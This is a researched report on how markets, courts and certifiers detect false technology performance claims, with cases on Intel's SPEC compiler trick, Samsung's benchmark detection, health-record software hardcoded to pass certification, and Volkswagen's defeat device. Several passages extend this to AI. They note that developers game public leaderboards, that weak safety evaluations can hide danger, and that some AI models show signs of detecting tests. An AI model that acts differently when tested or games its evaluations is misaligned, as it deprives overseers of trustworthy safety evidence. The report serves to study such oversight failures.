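# How well markets, courts and certifiers have caught false claims about technology performance

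## Three ways a false performance claim can be caught

Companies that sell technology usually publish figures on how well it works, such as how fast a processor runs, how often a diagnostic tool finds the disease, or how much a car pollutes. Outsiders mostly have to trust these figures because the company ran the tests. Markets, courts and certifiers might each catch a false one. In markets, customers and competitors can expose the false figure, and customers can buy elsewhere. Courts can hear a lawsuit over it, and certifiers can test the product themselves. How reliable these checks are is an old question that now also applies to developers of advanced AI, whose own tests supply much of what outsiders know about their models.

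*Mismeasured performance* means a published performance figure that differs materially from how the product does in ordinary use. It has three main sources:

- **Fraud.** A company reports results that it knows no test produced.
- **Selective testing.** A company tries a device in ten clinics and publishes the results from the best three.
- **An unsuitable test.** A company honestly measures a diagnostic tool on one hospital's patients, then sells it to hospitals whose patients are different.

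The standard protection against an unsuitable test is *external validation*, in which someone other than the maker tests the product on data or people the maker did not use. *Test gaming* means building or tuning a product to do well on a known test without the ability the test is meant to measure. It can fall under more than one source of false claims, because a company that does it may be lying or may have come to believe its own score.

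Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, publish results from benchmarks and safety evaluations. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred programming problems that a computer marks, and developers quote the scores to show that their model beats others. A *safety evaluation* assesses whether a model can or will do serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and developers use it to decide whether and how to develop or release the model. A high benchmark score at least shows that the model produced the right answers, by whatever means, but a reassuring safety result may only mean that the test was too weak to reveal the danger. An inflated benchmark score misleads customers, while a mistaken safety evaluation can cause *third-party harm*, which falls on people who neither sold nor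 bought the product.

### Competition

Competition disciplines sellers when buyers can see that a claim is false. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* (1974) builds on a distinction he drew in 1970 between search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which buyers can inspect before paying, and experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, which they can judge only through use. A seller gains little by lying about the style of a dress, since the customer can look at it and leave. A customer misled about the tuna can respond mainly by buying another brand next time.

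The prospect of losing repeat buyers is sometimes too weak to deter a false claim. Nelson's formula for profit is *mI* + *mIr* − *A*, where *m* is the profit on each sale, *I* is the number of first-time buyers, *r* is the chance that a buyer comes back, and *A* is the cost of advertising. A false claim lowers *r*, so it loses money unless it also raises *I*. In an invented example, an honest claim attracts 100 buyers at $10 profit each and 80% of them return, so the seller makes $1,800 before advertising costs. If a false claim attracts 200 buyers and only 10% return, the seller makes $2,200. The temptation to make false claims should be greatest for things people buy once or keep for many years, like a hip implant or a hospital's record system.

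Buyers cannot judge other qualities even after use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added these to Nelson's classification, and economists call products that have them credence goods. Car repair is a common example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, include software among their examples. Many performance claims also concern qualities of this kind. A doctor who uses a warning tool sees its alarms but cannot tell from a few dozen patients whether it catches 80% of cases or 60%.

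In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed how hidden quality can affect a market, with used cars as his example. In dollar terms, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they will pay only what the average car on sale is worth to them.

At a price of $2,000, every owner is willing to sell, but the average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $2,000. At $1,500, the owners of the best cars withdraw, and the average car left is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer. For any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer. No car sells, because the price is always more than the average car is worth to a buyer.

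Published performance figures could rescue a market in which buyers can't judge quality for themselves, but only if buyers trust the figures. False figures destroy that trust, so Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money that cheated buyers lose. He saw guarantees, brand names and licensing as partial remedies. However, the buyers in his market are not fooled, because they know the average quality and refuse to overpay. Buyers who believe a false figure keep buying, so the market looks healthy despite the deception.

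Dulleck and colleagues tested several remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers learned what each customer needed, then chose what to supply and what to charge. The experimenters varied four conditions in all sixteen combinations: whether sellers had to supply adequate quality (liability), whether customers could verify what they had received (verifiability), whether they could recognise sellers from earlier rounds (reputation), and whether they could choose among sellers (competition). Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability, sellers often supplied inadequate quality and competition made the market no more efficient. Liability had a large effect and reputation had little. Unlike any court, however, the experiment made it impossible to supply inadequate quality under liability, so customers didn't have to notice or prove a problem.

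Theoretical work is no more encouraging about competition alone. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models customers who cannot assess what they need before or after buying, and finds no equilibrium without fraud. For ordinary consumer goods, a review from about 1980, in the archive of the US standards agency NIST, covers three studies that compared prices with the quality ratings in consumer-testing magazines. The average rank correlation was 0.36 for 1960–67 and 0.27 for 1970–77, where 1 would mean that more expensive products were always better. Price is not a performance claim, so this is indirect evidence at best, but it suggests that buyers rewarded quality unreliably even when independent testers had published results.

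Rivals may be better than customers at catching false claims, if they can obtain the product and are willing to have their own figures scrutinised in return. They have the expertise to test a competitor's product and a commercial reason to publicise a bad result.

### Courts

A court can make a company hand over documents and pay damages, which no customer can do. But somebody has to bring the case, and that person usually needs to suspect already that the claim is wrong. Four legal routes matter most.

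*Product liability* lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker or seller. US plaintiffs typically rely on warranty, negligence and strict liability, the three theories in the University of Iowa's *Products Liability*. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. According to the encyclopedia entry *Product Liability*, the plaintiff must instead prove that the item was defective, that the defect caused the injury, and that it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Injured third parties, such as bystanders, can sue as well as buyers.

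The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies strict rules of this sort to software, for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the maker fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Compensation covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so someone whose software just works less well than its maker promised gets nothing under these rules. Property and data in purely professional use are also excluded.

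*False-advertising* law lets a business sue over untrue claims that cost it trade. Beebe (2018), in *Trademark Law*, reprints a court's list of what the plaintiff must prove under the Lanham Act, the main federal statute:

1. The defendant made a false or misleading statement of fact about a product.
2. The statement deceived, or could deceive, a substantial share of potential customers.
3. The deception was likely to influence what they bought.
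4. The product was in interstate commerce.
5. The statement injured the plaintiff or was likely to.

Consumers cannot sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act. According to Stanford's summary of *Lexmark Int'l, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs who lose business because the advertising deceived customers.

The requirement of a "statement of fact" excludes *puffery*, praise too vague for anyone to prove false. One of the rulings that Beebe reprints gives "the most advanced home gaming system in the universe" as an example. A claim of 95% accuracy can be tested, so a company that publishes numbers runs a legal risk that a company with only slogans avoids. Courts assume that a literally false claim misled buyers, whereas a plaintiff challenging a true but misleading claim must bring evidence, such as a survey, that it misleads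 people. Selective testing often produces claims of the second kind, since every published result is real.

*Whistleblower suits* let a private person sue on the US government's behalf under the False Claims Act. The plaintiff must show that the defendant knowingly made a false claim for government money or knowingly withheld money it owed the government. A losing defendant pays triple damages plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 such suits in fiscal year 2025, according to the US Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Only this route pays insiders for what they know, though its constitutionality is being challenged. In September 2026 a federal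 appeals court rejected one objection and sent others back to a lower court, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026).

*Securities fraud* suits let investors recover losses from a company that misled them. In the US, investors generally have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money as a result.

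Much of the law against false performance claims doesn't reach a company that honestly relied on an unsuitable test. Whistleblower and securities suits require knowledge or recklessness. Product liability and false-advertising law can reach honest mistakes, but only where somebody was hurt or a business lost sales. A customer whose product only performs worse than claimed must rely on contract law, state consumer-protection statutes or a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission.

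### Certifiers

A *certification body* tests or audits a product against a standard and declares that it conforms. It should be able to detect problems that buyers cannot see, because it has the equipment and skill and can check a product before anyone relies on it. But a certificate shows only that the product met the standard. If the standard's test is unlike ordinary use, even a careful and honest certifier can still pass a product that fails its users.

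The other weakness is that the company under inspection often chooses and pays its inspector, an arrangement known as *auditee pays*, which gives the inspector a reason to keep the company happy. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how this affects pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's rules already limited auditors to three years at the same plant and made inaccurate reports punishable by loss of licence. Yet an audit often cost less than taking the required readings would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 29% of ordinary audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

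For half of the 473 plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, rechecked a fifth of their readings without warning and, in the second year, tied their pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers tested the four changes as a package, the experiment cannot show which had the largest effect. Smokestacks are also very different from software, so the results may not carry over. Some auditors worked under both the old and new arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

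### What counts as caught

"Caught" can mean four things, and each can happen without the others. *Detection* means the error becomes known, and *correction* means the company changes the claim or the product. *Redress* means the people harmed receive compensation, and *deterrence* means other companies are discouraged from making similar false claims.

A case in Beebe's casebook shows how a competitor can catch a false claim by testing the product and suing. In August 1999 Clorox, which made Glad-Lock storage bags, began running television commercials in which water poured out of a rival Ziploc bag with an animated goldfish inside. S.C. Johnson, the maker of Ziploc, sued on 4 November. Its expert filled Ziploc bags with water and turned them upside down, and 37% did not leak at all. The judge found that only about one in ten leaked as fast as the commercials showed, and banned the commercials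 on 7 January 2000.

The false claim was detected and banned in about five months, partly because anyone could test it with a bag and some water. The ban gave shoppers no redress and did not deter even Clorox, which released a modified ad in February. The same judge found that ad literally false too and banned it in April.

Comparing cases like this requires the same facts about each: what the maker claimed, the true figure, who found the gap, what each institution did about it, and what changed afterwards. It also requires the *detection lag*, which is the time from the first false claim, or the first sale based on it, to public exposure.

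Any collection of such cases includes only the false claims that somebody detected, so ten exposed claims might be ten out of twelve or ten out of a thousand. The recorded delays before detection are probably too short, because some of the longest-lasting errors haven't been found yet. Known cases probably also lean towards large gaps between claimed and actual performance, visible injuries, and defendants rich enough to be worth suing. A single case can prove that a certifier or a market missed an error for years, but working out how often that happens requires estimates of undetected wrongdoing, which researchers have attempted for corporate fraud.

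## Processor benchmarks and the industry body that polices them

Competition has a good chance of catching false claims about processors. Only a few firms make them, each can buy and test the others' chips, and the biggest customers employ people who can read a benchmark table. The industry also has a body that polices benchmark results, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). A few workstation makers founded this non-profit consortium in 1988 because they thought buyers needed realistic, standard speed tests. It now has more than 120 members, according to a SPEC self-description quoted in a reader comment on Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. Members include Intel and AMD, the main rivals in server processors, and server makers such as HPE and Dell.

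### How a machine gets its score

SPEC CPU 2017 consists of 43 benchmarks in four suites. Most come from real applications. One compresses files, another plays Go, and a third, xalancbmk, converts XML documents into formats such as web pages. Many come in two versions. The speed version measures how quickly a machine finishes one job, and the rate version runs many copies at once to measure how much work the machine completes in a given time.

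Each test produces a ratio that compares the machine with an old reference computer. On an ASUS server listed by SPEC (2021), for example, xalancbmk ran 13.2 times as fast as on the reference computer. The overall score for a suite of ten tests is the geometric mean of the ratios, which means multiplying them together and taking the tenth root:

score = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₁₀)^(1/10)

If one test runs *g* times as fast as before, the score rises by a factor of *g*^(1/10). Doubling the speed of a single test therefore raises the score by about 7%.

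The tester is usually the company that sells the computer. It runs each program either three times, reporting the median, or twice, reporting the slower run. SPEC's software checks that the answers are correct. The tester must disclose the hardware, software and settings in enough detail for others to reproduce the score. It can then submit the result to a SPEC subcommittee, which reviews it before putting it on SPEC's website. Since SPEC's members compete with one another, the reviewers may well work for the tester's rivals.

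SPEC's checks still fall well short of an audit. In its rules for testers, SPEC (2020) assumes that the tester is honest and acknowledges that it has no independent auditor. Companies that follow the rules can publish scores without review. If SPEC suspects a breach, it can investigate and require a new test.

### Why compilers are the weak point

SPEC supplies its tests as source code, the form programmers write in, and the tester uses a compiler to translate it into instructions for the processor. A good compiler rearranges the work to make it run faster. Intel makes compilers as well as processors, and server makers often use its compilers when they test Intel-based machines. Raising a score with a better compiler is legitimate, because customers can use the same compiler to speed up their own programs. But engineers can also build a compiler that recognises a particular benchmark and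 applies a trick that helps little else.

Rule 1.4 is meant to prevent this. Under it, a published score counts as a claim that each technique behind the score improves "a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". The manufacturer must also recommend the technique for such programs, document it and make it generally available. SPEC concedes in the same rule that it is sometimes hard to tell a legitimate improvement that happens to help the benchmark from one aimed only at the benchmark.

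Other rules are easier to enforce. Testers can't use compiler settings that refer to a benchmark's files or variables by name. For the "base" score, they must also use the same settings for all programs in a suite that are written in the same language, with narrow exceptions. An optional "peak" score allows separate tuning for each test. However, a compiler that recognises the benchmark automatically needs no special setting, so a server maker could follow these rules and unknowingly publish an inflated score.

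### The ruling on Intel's compiler

In February 2024 the server review site ServeTheHome noticed that SPEC had added a warning to more than 2,000 Intel results, and was the first to report it, in *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024). Later coverage put the number above 2,600. Most of the flagged results were for servers with Sapphire Rapids processors, the fourth generation of Intel's Xeon Scalable line.

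SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up the xalancbmk test through a transformation with narrow applicability, and said it would stop publishing results that relied on this. SPEC gave no technical details in the warning. As a hypothetical example, a compiler could arrange data in memory to suit the particular documents the test processes, which might not help a customer with different documents.

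Phoronix, a site that covers Linux performance, estimated that the trick could add 9% to the overall integer speed score and around 4% to the overall integer rate score, according to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. To add 9% to the overall score, the compiler had to make xalancbmk about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10). Adding 4% required making it about 1.5 times as fast (1.04^10). Making xalancbmk alone 9% faster would have raised the overall score by only about 0.9% (1.09^(1/10) ≈ 1.009).

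SPEC's database allows a rough check because HPE tested two similar servers with the same processor model, using an affected compiler for one result (SPEC, 2023) and a later compiler for the other (SPEC, 2024).

| Integer rate, base | March 2023, affected compiler | April 2024, later compiler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| xalancbmk | 1,140 | 839 | −26% |
| exchange2 | 986 | 1,250 | +27% |
| Each of the other eight tests | – | – | within 2% |
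| Overall score | 601 | 594 | −1% |

The affected compiler made xalancbmk 36% faster, enough to raise the overall score by about 3%, which is roughly in line with Phoronix's estimate. Yet the two overall scores are almost the same, because exchange2, a program that generates Sudoku puzzles, ran much faster in the later test. Anyone who compared only the overall scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

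Phoronix's 9% estimate for the speed score is harder to check, because the results compared here come from different processors. Xalancbmk had a ratio of 13.2 on the ASUS server, which used a 2021 compiler. SPEC (2023) lists a ratio of 31.6 for a newer xFusion server tested with software from December 2022. Four other tests improved by 13% to 43% between the two machines, so better hardware explains only part of the increase. After allowing for hardware gains of that size, xalancbmk is still about 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast, which would add 5% to 8% to the overall score. The 9% estimate therefore looks a little high but plausible.

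### Who found it, and how late

It isn't clear who found the problem. Morphy, in *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*, attributes the discovery to an internal SPEC audit but names no source. SPEC did not immediately reply to TechRadar's request for more information. A rival's engineer on the review committee could have found it, but there is no public evidence of that either.

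The inflated scores stood for months. SPEC published one, for an xFusion server, on 11 April 2023, and the version of that page with the warning is dated 29 January 2024, more than nine months later (SPEC, 2023). Another affected result, from HPE, is dated December 2022 (SPEC, 2022). Phoronix traced the problem to compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0, so the earliest inflated results may have gone undetected for close to two years.

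The evidence was public throughout, because SPEC publishes the ratio for every test. ServeTheHome's follow-up article, *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, showed the effect with only two results. It compared an HPE server from the Sapphire Rapids generation with a Dell server that had newer, faster processors and a later compiler. The Dell server scored higher on nine of the ten tests and lower only on xalancbmk. An expert could have found a similar anomaly much earlier by comparing results from old and new compilers. If any did, they did not say so publicly.

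ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC and Intel had dealt with the matter some time before SPEC added the warnings, because Intel had already removed the optimisation from version 2023.2.3 of its compiler. If so, some people in the industry knew the scores were inflated before the public did, and buyers kept seeing those scores in the meantime.

### What happened to Intel and its customers

SPEC left the results in its database "for historical reference", with the original scores still displayed alongside the warning, although several outlets reported that it had "invalidated" them. Intel told TechRadar that it respected the decision. No lawsuit or refund seems to have followed.

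A few per cent could still have mattered to a purchase. A file on a Polish procurement platform contains a November 2022 printout of SPEC's *CPU2017 Integer Rate Result* (2021) for a Dell server, which suggests that bidders or buyers use these scores in tenders. If a tender had required a score of at least 600, HPE's server would have qualified with 601, but without the extra speed on xalancbmk it would have scored about 583. A bidder that lost to HPE would have had grounds for complaint but, before February 2024, no easy way of knowing it.

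It is less certain that Intel meant to deceive anyone. Morphy wrote that Intel cheated. A ServeTheHome reader offered a more innocent explanation, that engineers run the same tests before each compiler release and so end up tuning the compiler to them. SPEC's reference to prior knowledge of the dataset makes pure accident hard to believe, but SPEC ruled on what the compiler did. Unlike a plaintiff in a whistleblower or securities suit, it didn't have to prove intent or recklessness.

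The same reader blamed testing bodies for relying on one test for too long. That criticism partly applies here. SPEC (2026) lists a CPU 2017 result tested in March 2026, about nine years after the benchmark came out. Keeping a test for years lets people compare old and new machines, but it also gives engineers time to learn its quirks.

SPEC ran into a version of this problem with its first suite, released in 1989. One of the ten tests, matrix300, multiplied large matrices and spent nearly all its time on a single line of code. Compiler writers learned to split the matrices into blocks small enough for the processor's fast memory. Hennessy and Patterson show in their computer design textbooks that this made matrix300 about nine times as fast on an IBM workstation. By the formula above, that alone would raise the overall score by about 25%.

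Unlike Intel's trick, blocking also helps many real programs that work with matrices. The overall score was still misleading for customers who ran other kinds of software. SPEC sensibly dropped the flawed matrix300 test from its 1992 suite, but that would not have been enough against a compiler built to recognise the next test.

### Where rivalry did less

Phone makers compete at least as hard as chip makers, and anyone can download the popular phone benchmarks. Samsung released the Galaxy S4 in April 2013. That July, the review site AnandTech followed up a post on a hardware forum and reported that one version of the phone ran its graphics processor at 533 MHz in certain benchmark apps but at no more than 480 MHz in games. The phone's software contained a list of benchmark apps to recognise. Samsung replied that some ordinary apps, such as the camera, could also use the higher speed.

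A hobbyist and a review site exposed the Galaxy S4's special treatment of benchmark apps in only about three months. Samsung's competitors had good reason to stay quiet, since a company that games the same tests gains little from drawing attention to the practice. In October 2013 AnandTech reported that almost every phone maker it had examined, except Apple and Motorola, had sold at least one device that gave benchmark apps special treatment.

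Buyers of the S4 sued in 2014. Samsung tried to force the dispute into private arbitration under terms in a brochure packed with the phone, but a federal appeals court refused in January 2017. In 2019 Samsung agreed to a settlement that included $2.8 million in cash and offered owners about $10 each. It also promised not to repeat the practice for three years. The money came six years after the exposure and was tiny next to the revenue from a phone that sold in the tens of millions. The settlement was probably a weak deterrent, and Morphy mentions further allegations, in 2020, that Samsung, Qualcomm and MediaTek faked Android results.

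AMD began selling its "Bulldozer" processors in October 2011 and advertised some models as having eight cores, the units that carry out a program's instructions. The cores came in pairs, and each pair shared some important circuits, including the unit for floating-point arithmetic. Buyers who sued in 2015 argued that these chips really had four cores. In August 2019, almost eight years after the first sales, AMD agreed to pay $12.1 million to settle the case, while denying that it had misled anyone. The settlement covered only certain models bought in California or through AMD's website.

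AMD had explained the shared design before the launch, and reviewers published speed tests as soon as the chips went on sale, so an expert could find out exactly how fast they were. People who relied on the words "eight-core" were worse off. Bad reviews reduced AMD's later sales, but this competitive pressure did nothing for those who had already paid. A court did provide redress, though slowly and only for some of the buyers.

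Some software companies use licence terms to block published comparisons. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published benchmark results in which Oracle's database performed badly. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies did the same, and programmers still call such terms DeWitt clauses. Customers who run a product on their own data are best able to check its maker's figures, but these clauses stop them from freely publishing their results.

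Competition can sometimes end these bans. Databricks, a data-analysis company, dropped its own in November 2021 during a public argument with its rival Snowflake over whose product was faster. Public anger can also end them. In August 2018 Intel attached a ban on publishing benchmarks to a security update that could slow its processors, then withdrew the ban within days. In both cases, though, the company's audience knew what a benchmark was and cared about the ban.

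### What made processors easier to police

Intel's compiler trick could be discovered because several conditions held at once. SPEC's tests and detailed results were public, a competitor could rerun a test for little more than the cost of a server, and large buyers understood the numbers. AMD also had a commercial reason to look for problems in Intel's scores, and a seat in SPEC, which could act on them. Databases under DeWitt clauses lacked public results, and the phone market lacked rivals that weren't gaming the tests themselves. Buyers of Bulldozer chips had public tests but often not the expertise to use them. The rivals' motive seems the most fragile of these conditions, since it disappears once everyone adopts the same trick. It could fail in the same way on the public leaderboards that rank AI models, where developers have also gamed the tests.

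Members of an industry body can still distrust its benchmarks. In 2011 AMD left BAPCo, another benchmark consortium, complaining that its tests favoured Intel. SPEC has the advantage that anyone with a licence can read its tests' source code, so members can argue about specific lines.

Despite these advantages, the correction came too late to help most buyers. By the time SPEC marked the results, Intel had fixed its compiler and launched the successors to the Sapphire Rapids processors. Customers who had already bought servers because of the inflated scores would see the warning only if they looked up the results again online.

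## Health-record software and diesel cars built to pass their tests

Official tests are harder for buyers to ignore than SPEC scores, because the law may deny a subsidy to buyers of a product that fails an official test, or ban its sale. Makers of health-record software and diesel cars faced such tests, and several allegedly sold products that passed without meeting the requirement behind the test.

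### Why certification was worth money

Clinics and hospitals use electronic health record software to store patients' histories, prescriptions and test results. In 2009 the US Congress set up payments to encourage doctors to use it. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 over several years through Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, or up to $63,750 through Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Only certified software qualified, so few doctors had reason to buy uncertified products.

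To obtain certification, a vendor had to declare that its software met federal criteria and then pass testing by an independent, government-approved body, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. The vendor chose and paid the testing body, an auditee-pays arrangement. The government also published the test scripts, so vendors could see in advance the exact steps and sample data that testers would use. It had good reasons to publish them, since vendors needed to know what to build and every tester had to apply the same standard.

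### Sixteen drug codes

One of the criteria required software to record prescriptions using a standard set of drug codes, because clinics and pharmacies may record the same drug under different names. A program that properly meets this requirement looks up each prescribed drug in a complete database.

The certification test used only 16 of these codes. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, typed those 16 directly into its software ("hardcoding"). The product could then pass the test without being able to look up any other drug. Testing a drug outside those 16 would have exposed this.

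The software also allegedly failed to keep an accurate log of what users did, sometimes failed to record orders for scans or to check for drug interactions, and lacked required functions for moving patient data to another vendor's product. Some of these faults are almost impossible to notice in use. For example, if the software fails to warn about a dangerous combination of drugs, the doctor sees the same screen as for a safe one.

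### From Rikers Island to a settlement

Brendan Delaney, a software technician employed by New York City, found problems with eClinicalWorks while helping to introduce it at the Rikers Island jail complex. By his account, medication lists left out drugs that patients were taking and included drugs they had stopped. The software sometimes showed one patient's medication next to a doctor's notes about another.

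Delaney filed a whistleblower suit in Vermont in 2015. eClinicalWorks had not claimed the incentive payments, so the case rested on the argument that it had caused its customers to make false claims. The doctors told the government that they used properly certified software, which was untrue because the company had obtained the certificate by deception. The 16 codes also helped to show that the company acted knowingly, as the False Claims Act requires, because it was unlikely to have typed in exactly the codes on the test by accident.

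Courts keep these suits secret while the government investigates. The public learned of this one in May 2017, when the company agreed to settle, about four years after the software received the certificate at issue. eClinicalWorks and three of its founders took joint responsibility for almost all of the $155 million. A developer paid $50,000, and two project managers paid $15,000 each. Delaney received about $30 million, or 19% of the total. The company denied wrongdoing and said it had settled to avoid a long legal fight. No court ruled on the allegations.

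The settlement did more for customers than SPEC's warnings did for server buyers. For five years, eClinicalWorks had to warn customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated software free, let them move their data elsewhere without a penalty, and pay an outside organisation to review its quality control. But the settlement money went to the government and Delaney, and none went to patients or to doctors who had bought faulty software.

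### NextGen and other vendors

NextGen Healthcare agreed to pay $31 million in 2023 over allegations that it had passed the same kind of test in a different way. The Justice Department alleged in *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million* that the company relied on an auxiliary product designed only to run the test scripts. The software it then released to customers allegedly could not record vital signs, translate data into the required medical vocabularies or create complete clinical summaries. NextGen denied breaking the law, and this case also ended without a ruling.

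Two health professionals at a facility that used the software had brought the suit in 2018, five years before the settlement, and they shared $5.58 million. Secrecy protects an investigation, but it also means other customers can keep buying a product after the government has received detailed evidence against it.

NextGen was the fifth health-record company to settle with the federal prosecutor's office in Vermont. Greenway Health agreed to pay $57.25 million in 2019, after the government accused it of modifying the software it used in the test. Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million in 2020, in a case that also involved payments from an opioid maker. Modernizing Medicine agreed to pay $45 million in 2022. These settlements suggest that eClinicalWorks was not an isolated case, although an office that has won one large settlement probably attracts more whistleblowers with similar complaints.

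### What certifiers, rivals and customers noticed

There is no public evidence that eClinicalWorks's certifier suspected anything, and the government alleged that the company had hidden its software's faults from the certifier. Better-paid or more independent testers, like those in the Gujarat pollution experiment, would have helped only if they had also been allowed to run tests outside the script.

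Customers were better placed to notice that the software was faulty, but they could connect a faulty medication list with a false certificate only if they knew what certification required. Some vendors' contracts discouraged customers from comparing problems by forbidding them to share screenshots or describe faults publicly, much like the DeWitt clauses in database licences.

The government also accused both companies of paying for recommendations. NextGen allegedly gave credits, often worth as much as $10,000, to customers whose recommendation led to a sale. Buyers of complicated software rely heavily on the opinions of existing users, so such payments weaken one of the main ways a bad product could lose sales to its competitors.

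Rival vendors had the expertise to detect the trick, but none is known to have complained publicly. Greenway and NextGen later settled allegations of gaming the same kind of test, so at least those two would have had the same reason as the phone makers to keep quiet.

The government later tightened some rules and loosened others. In 2016 the US health department gave itself the power to review certified products directly, and Congress banned the gag clauses and required vendors to test their software in real clinical settings. Vendors design and run these tests themselves, and the first results were due in 2023. In September 2017, less than four months after the eClinicalWorks settlement, the department let vendors simply declare that they met 30 of the 55 test procedures. It also stopped requiring certifiers to randomly check products in use. The department wanted to reduce the burden on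 the industry, but random checks in clinics are among the few measures that might have caught NextGen's alleged substitution.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

The diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the US went further than hardcoding, because they behaved differently during the test. Before selling a new model, a carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets pollution limits. It applies for each model year and submits results from a published test procedure. A driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds with the car's wheels on a set of rollers called a dynamometer.

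Volkswagen agreed that the account of its fraud in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* was true. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the US, which was about to tighten its limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and lung disease. Supervisors concluded that they could not design a car that would both meet the new limits and attract enough American buyers. They had their staff write software that compared the car's movements with the published speed patterns used in emissions tests. If the pattern matched, the emission controls worked fully. Otherwise the software turned them down, and the car emitted far more NOx.

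Around 2012 parts of some Volkswagen cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. Volkswagen responded by improving the software that cheated the tests, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. From 2014 the cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. Engineers also made the software check the steering wheel's angle, because drivers don't turn corners on the rollers used for testing. Volkswagen installed these changes in existing cars through an update that it presented to owners and regulators as an improvement.

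US law calls such software a *defeat device*. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) breaks the idea into three parts: something that detects the test, a change in behaviour, and a resulting gap between test and normal use. The paper applies this to AI systems, and some AI models show signs of detecting when someone is testing them.

*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) points out that regulators relied on a single, precisely defined test set-up, which made it trivial for the engineers behind Volkswagen's fraud to identify the test and switch off emissions controls outside it.

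People inside the company also knew about the function. In May 2006 one engineer warned colleagues by email that it was "pure" cycle-beating. That autumn several engineers raised objections with the head of engine development, who told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. None of them is known to have gone to the regulators at the time. A whistleblower suit like Delaney's would have been difficult, because most of the cars went to private buyers.

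### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test how three European diesel models performed under America's stricter rules. It hoped to find clean cars it could hold up as an example to Europe. Thiruvengadam (2019), a researcher on the project, put the award at about $69,387.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, used portable equipment to measure each car's exhaust as it was driven. They drove five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road. They also had two of the cars tested on the official cycle in a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's pollution regulator. The results below are multiples of the US limit for NOx, about 0.043 grams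 per kilometre.

| Car | Official cycle in the laboratory | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | not tested | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road |

The road results were hard to dismiss because both Volkswagens comfortably passed the official laboratory test, which showed that their emission controls worked. The team had found no faults in any of the three cars, and it began the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. The BMW's results also showed that a diesel car could stay within the limit on most roads.

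The Passat also made a trip of almost 4,000 km between California and Washington State, averaging six times the limit, or about 16 times its own laboratory figure. But it stayed below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady speed, so a researcher who measured only those would have found nothing wrong.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The university named Volkswagen as the maker of the two high-emitting cars only after the scandal broke, in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

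### Why Volkswagen confessed

The results became public in March 2014, but Volkswagen did not admit to cheating for about 18 months. CARB and the EPA asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. The company replied with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical problems.

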